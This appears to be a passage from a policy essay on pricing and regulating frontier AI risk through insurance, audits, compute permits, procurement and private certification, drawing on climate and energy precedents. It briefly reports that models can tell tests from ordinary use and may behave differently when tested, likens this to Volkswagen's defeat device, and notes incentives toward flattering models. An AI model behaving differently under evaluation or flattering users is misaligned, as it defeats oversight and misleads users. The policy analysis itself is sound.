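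Insurers have handled other dangers well when they had planned for them. Cyber insurance was profitable in 2017 despite two huge cyberattacks that year, one of which cost insurers about $3 billion. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and got through COVID-19 without much trouble. Insurers that covered business interruption had not planned for long lockdowns and lost heavily.

The worst failure came with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers had been covering terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and they lost $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

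AI poses both known dangers and ones nobody has imagined. Insurers could charge at least something to cover the known ones, such as AI-assisted bioweapons and models that escape control. They can't charge for the others, which is why Trout wants the law to make insurers search for new threats. He also admits that they will struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Insurers might have to base premiums on cruder measures, such as how widely a company sells its models. That would discourage companies from selling risky models so widely, but it would do little to reward better safety work.

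### What a discount for an audit can buy

Suppose a company can either release a new model now or wait three months for an outside audit. The figures here are invented. Without the audit, the model has an 8% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident. Fixing the faults that the audit finds lowers the chance to 5%. The audit costs $10 million, the delay costs another $50 million in lost profit, and the company will sell the model for two years. An insurer charges a premium equal to the loss it expects.

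| Company | Yearly cost of the risk without the audit | Yearly cost with the audit | Saving over two years | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $500 million of assets | $40 million | $25 million | $30 million | −$30 million |
| Uninsured, but able to pay $2 billion | $160 million | $100 million | $120 million | $60 million |
| Insured for $2 billion | $160 million | $100 million | $120 million | $60 million |

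Insurance changes only the poorer company's decision, because the richer one would have waited anyway. This is why Trout says that fair premiums alone do nothing to slow a race. Such premiums could still help if the richer company's managers were overconfident. If the managers thought the chance of an accident was 2%, and that the audit would lower it to 1.25%, they would expect the audit to save only $30 million and would release the model at once. A premium based on the true risk would correct their estimate.

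When a rival is about to release a similar model, the insured company will still wait for the audit if being first is worth less than $60 million. In a market that yields $2 billion of profit over the two years, $60 million comes from only three percentage points of market share. In the earlier example of two competing firms, the early entrant got 80% of the market instead of 50%, a gain that would be worth $600 million here.

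No discount could outweigh the first-mover gain. Even if the insurer charged nothing after an audit, the company would save $320 million. Subtracting the $60 million cost of waiting leaves $260 million, the largest first-mover gain a discount could offset. Premiums are also small relative to the largest companies' revenue, since $160 million is about 0.2% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

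An insurer could do much more by refusing to cover the model until the audit was finished. If one insurer covered all the leading developers, it would have no reason to favor any of them and could hold them all to the same standard. But it would then decide who may release a model, much as a licensing agency does, and the government would have to check that it was neither too lenient nor too cautious.

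### Making danger cheaper to see

Insurers, courts and customers can reward safety only if they can observe it. Some AI researchers therefore want to make dangerous behaviour easier and cheaper to detect, and they see environmental policy as an encouraging example.

In the past, when oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, outsiders seldom knew which site was responsible. Satellites can now trace a big leak to a particular operator, and some operators have made repairs within days of being told about a leak. A law the EU adopted in 2024 will require importers to show that foreign producers measure their methane emissions about as carefully as European producers must.

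Fuel-economy rules depended on the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that allows a car to be driven in place. US officials used it to put every model through the same test. Carmakers then had a figure to meet, and buyers could use the results to compare models.

AI has few tests like this. METR can spend months of staff time on a single set of tests. Software that did more of the work might make thorough checks routine, and the checks might get cheaper with use, as solar panels did. Other tools could let an auditor analyse a model on secure hardware without being able to copy it, which would remove one reason companies give for keeping outsiders away.

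Better information creates an incentive by itself only when the person who receives it has something to lose. When the danger is to outsiders, measuring it is useful mainly because a regulator, court or insurer can act on the result. A public ranking can even make things worse if it is based on which answers users prefer, because developers then have a reason to make their models more flattering.

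Companies can also cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. AI models may also behave differently when tested, without anyone programming them to. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use.

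A small research team helped expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on real roads, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. Auditors could likewise check samples of what a model does for real customers, if they found a way to protect customers' privacy. This would work better for detecting flattery than for detecting rare catastrophes, which may not appear in any sample.

Governments have partly adopted this approach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. But there are few agreed tests, so companies still largely decide how to assess their own models.

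### Permits for computing power

A carbon market needs something that officials can count, and AI companies do use something countable. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes that a regulator limit the total computing power available for high-stakes training, issue permits for it and let developers trade them. A developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training. Suppose permits cost $1 million each and a training run uses 100 units of computing power. If a careful developer needs 50 permits and a careless one needs 200, good safeguards are worth $150 million. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

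The precedent is the EU carbon market, which opened in 2005. Governments issued too many permits at first, and by 2007 their price had fallen almost to zero. Regulators later tightened the limit, and Christoph reports that the emissions the market covers have fallen by about 47%. Subsidies for wind and solar power also contributed to that fall.

But computing power is a much weaker guide to danger than carbon dioxide emissions are to warming. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, and warming rises roughly in proportion to total emissions, by about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The same amount of computing power might be used for a weather forecast or for a model that can design a virus. Two models that took the same amount of computing power to train can also have very different safeguards.

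The relationship also changes over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needs 800 permits today would need only 100 in two years, and the regulator would have to cut the limit by seven eighths to keep the most capable models at the same level. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer after training, and a limit on training would not account for either.

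Christoph admits that "compute is not harm" and that companies might split up their training to stay below a threshold. He would use independent evaluations to decide how many permits each developer needs. This helps, but it requires officials to measure danger, which counting computing power was supposed to avoid. They would be adjusting the permits by guesswork unless they could measure danger well enough to adjust them fairly, in which case they could charge for danger directly.

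Weil draws the opposite lesson from the carbon comparison and prefers liability for AI. A tax suits carbon better than lawsuits do because scientists know roughly how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, it is hard to say how much risk a given decision adds, but people may be able to trace harm to a particular model.

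Permits for computing power make more sense as a way to slow AI development than as a way to charge companies for the danger they create. If the leading companies want to slow down together, they can at least all measure computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whether a limit would also make AI safer depends on how many firms are competing.

No country appears to have adopted tradable permits for computing power. The EU and California use computing power only to decide which developers their rules cover. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is ten times higher.

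### Government customers and private regulators

Governments can refuse to buy AI systems that fall short of a safety standard. Suppliers then earn money by meeting the standard, and they have to show that they meet it before the sale. In 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard, which required computers to use less power when idle. The order helped make this feature normal for all buyers, because manufacturers had little reason to build a second, more wasteful version.

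AI companies might not follow that pattern. Anthropic has already built special versions of Claude for national security agencies, so protections in a government version might not reach other customers. Government contracts, such as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, are also worth modest sums. States, hospitals and universities could have more influence if they adopted the same standard.

A larger problem is that the customer may want less safety, as the Pentagon did when it insisted on "any lawful use". Existing purchasing rules for AI serve whatever purpose the government in power chooses. In July 2025, for example, President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral.

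Private regulators could in principle be more consistent. In Ball's proposal, the government licenses private organisations to write standards and certify developers. Joining is voluntary, but a certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The developer pays for certification up front, then pays less in damages if an accident happens. Private organisations could also hire people who understand frontier models, and could update their standards faster than a legislature can.

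Ball would reduce companies' liability as a reward for certification, while Weil would increase it. If the certificates turned out to be poor evidence of safety, the public would have given up its right to sue and received nothing in return.

Europe has used private certifiers for medical devices for decades, with some serious failures. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while holding a certificate from the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifier, as factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. A government could adopt the remedy that worked in Gujarat, or withdraw licences from lenient certifiers. Trout would rather rely on insurers, because they lose money when they miss a problem. This is a good argument, although his employer would benefit from that choice.

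California legislators have been considering private bodies of this kind since 2025, and OpenAI endorsed one such bill in September.

### Where the climate comparison breaks down

Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons for AI from energy policy. Governments should act on even a small chance of catastrophe. Communities accept large projects more readily when they share the benefits. Governments can put part of an industry's profits into a permanent public fund, as Norway and Alaska have done with oil money. Governments should also prepare for job losses before they happen.

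Only the lesson about catastrophe directly concerns safety. It comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, who argued in 2014 that strong climate policy is worthwhile even if a collapse of civilisation is unlikely, because the loss would be so great. The same reasoning applies to AI, whose risks are also global, uncertain and possibly irreversible. The other lessons concern whether the public will tolerate the industry. Local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of investment in US data centres, according to one estimate cited by Resources.

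The worst effects of climate change are decades away or more, while some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within a few years. Europe issued too many carbon permits and the price collapsed, but it had time to try again. There might not be time to replace an AI policy that failed as badly in its first years.

Clean energy also had an advantage that AI safety lacks. Solar panels make the same electricity as coal plants, so once solar power was cheaper, even people who cared nothing about the climate had a reason to buy it. A safeguard against bioweapons doesn't replace anything customers already pay for. Even if its cost falls almost to zero, as the cost of Anthropic's filters did, customers will have no reason of their own to ask for it, so a rule will still be needed.

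Climate politics is not encouraging either. Resources notes that the list of beneficial policies the US government has not adopted grows every year. A carbon price is still on that list, although carbon emissions are far easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.
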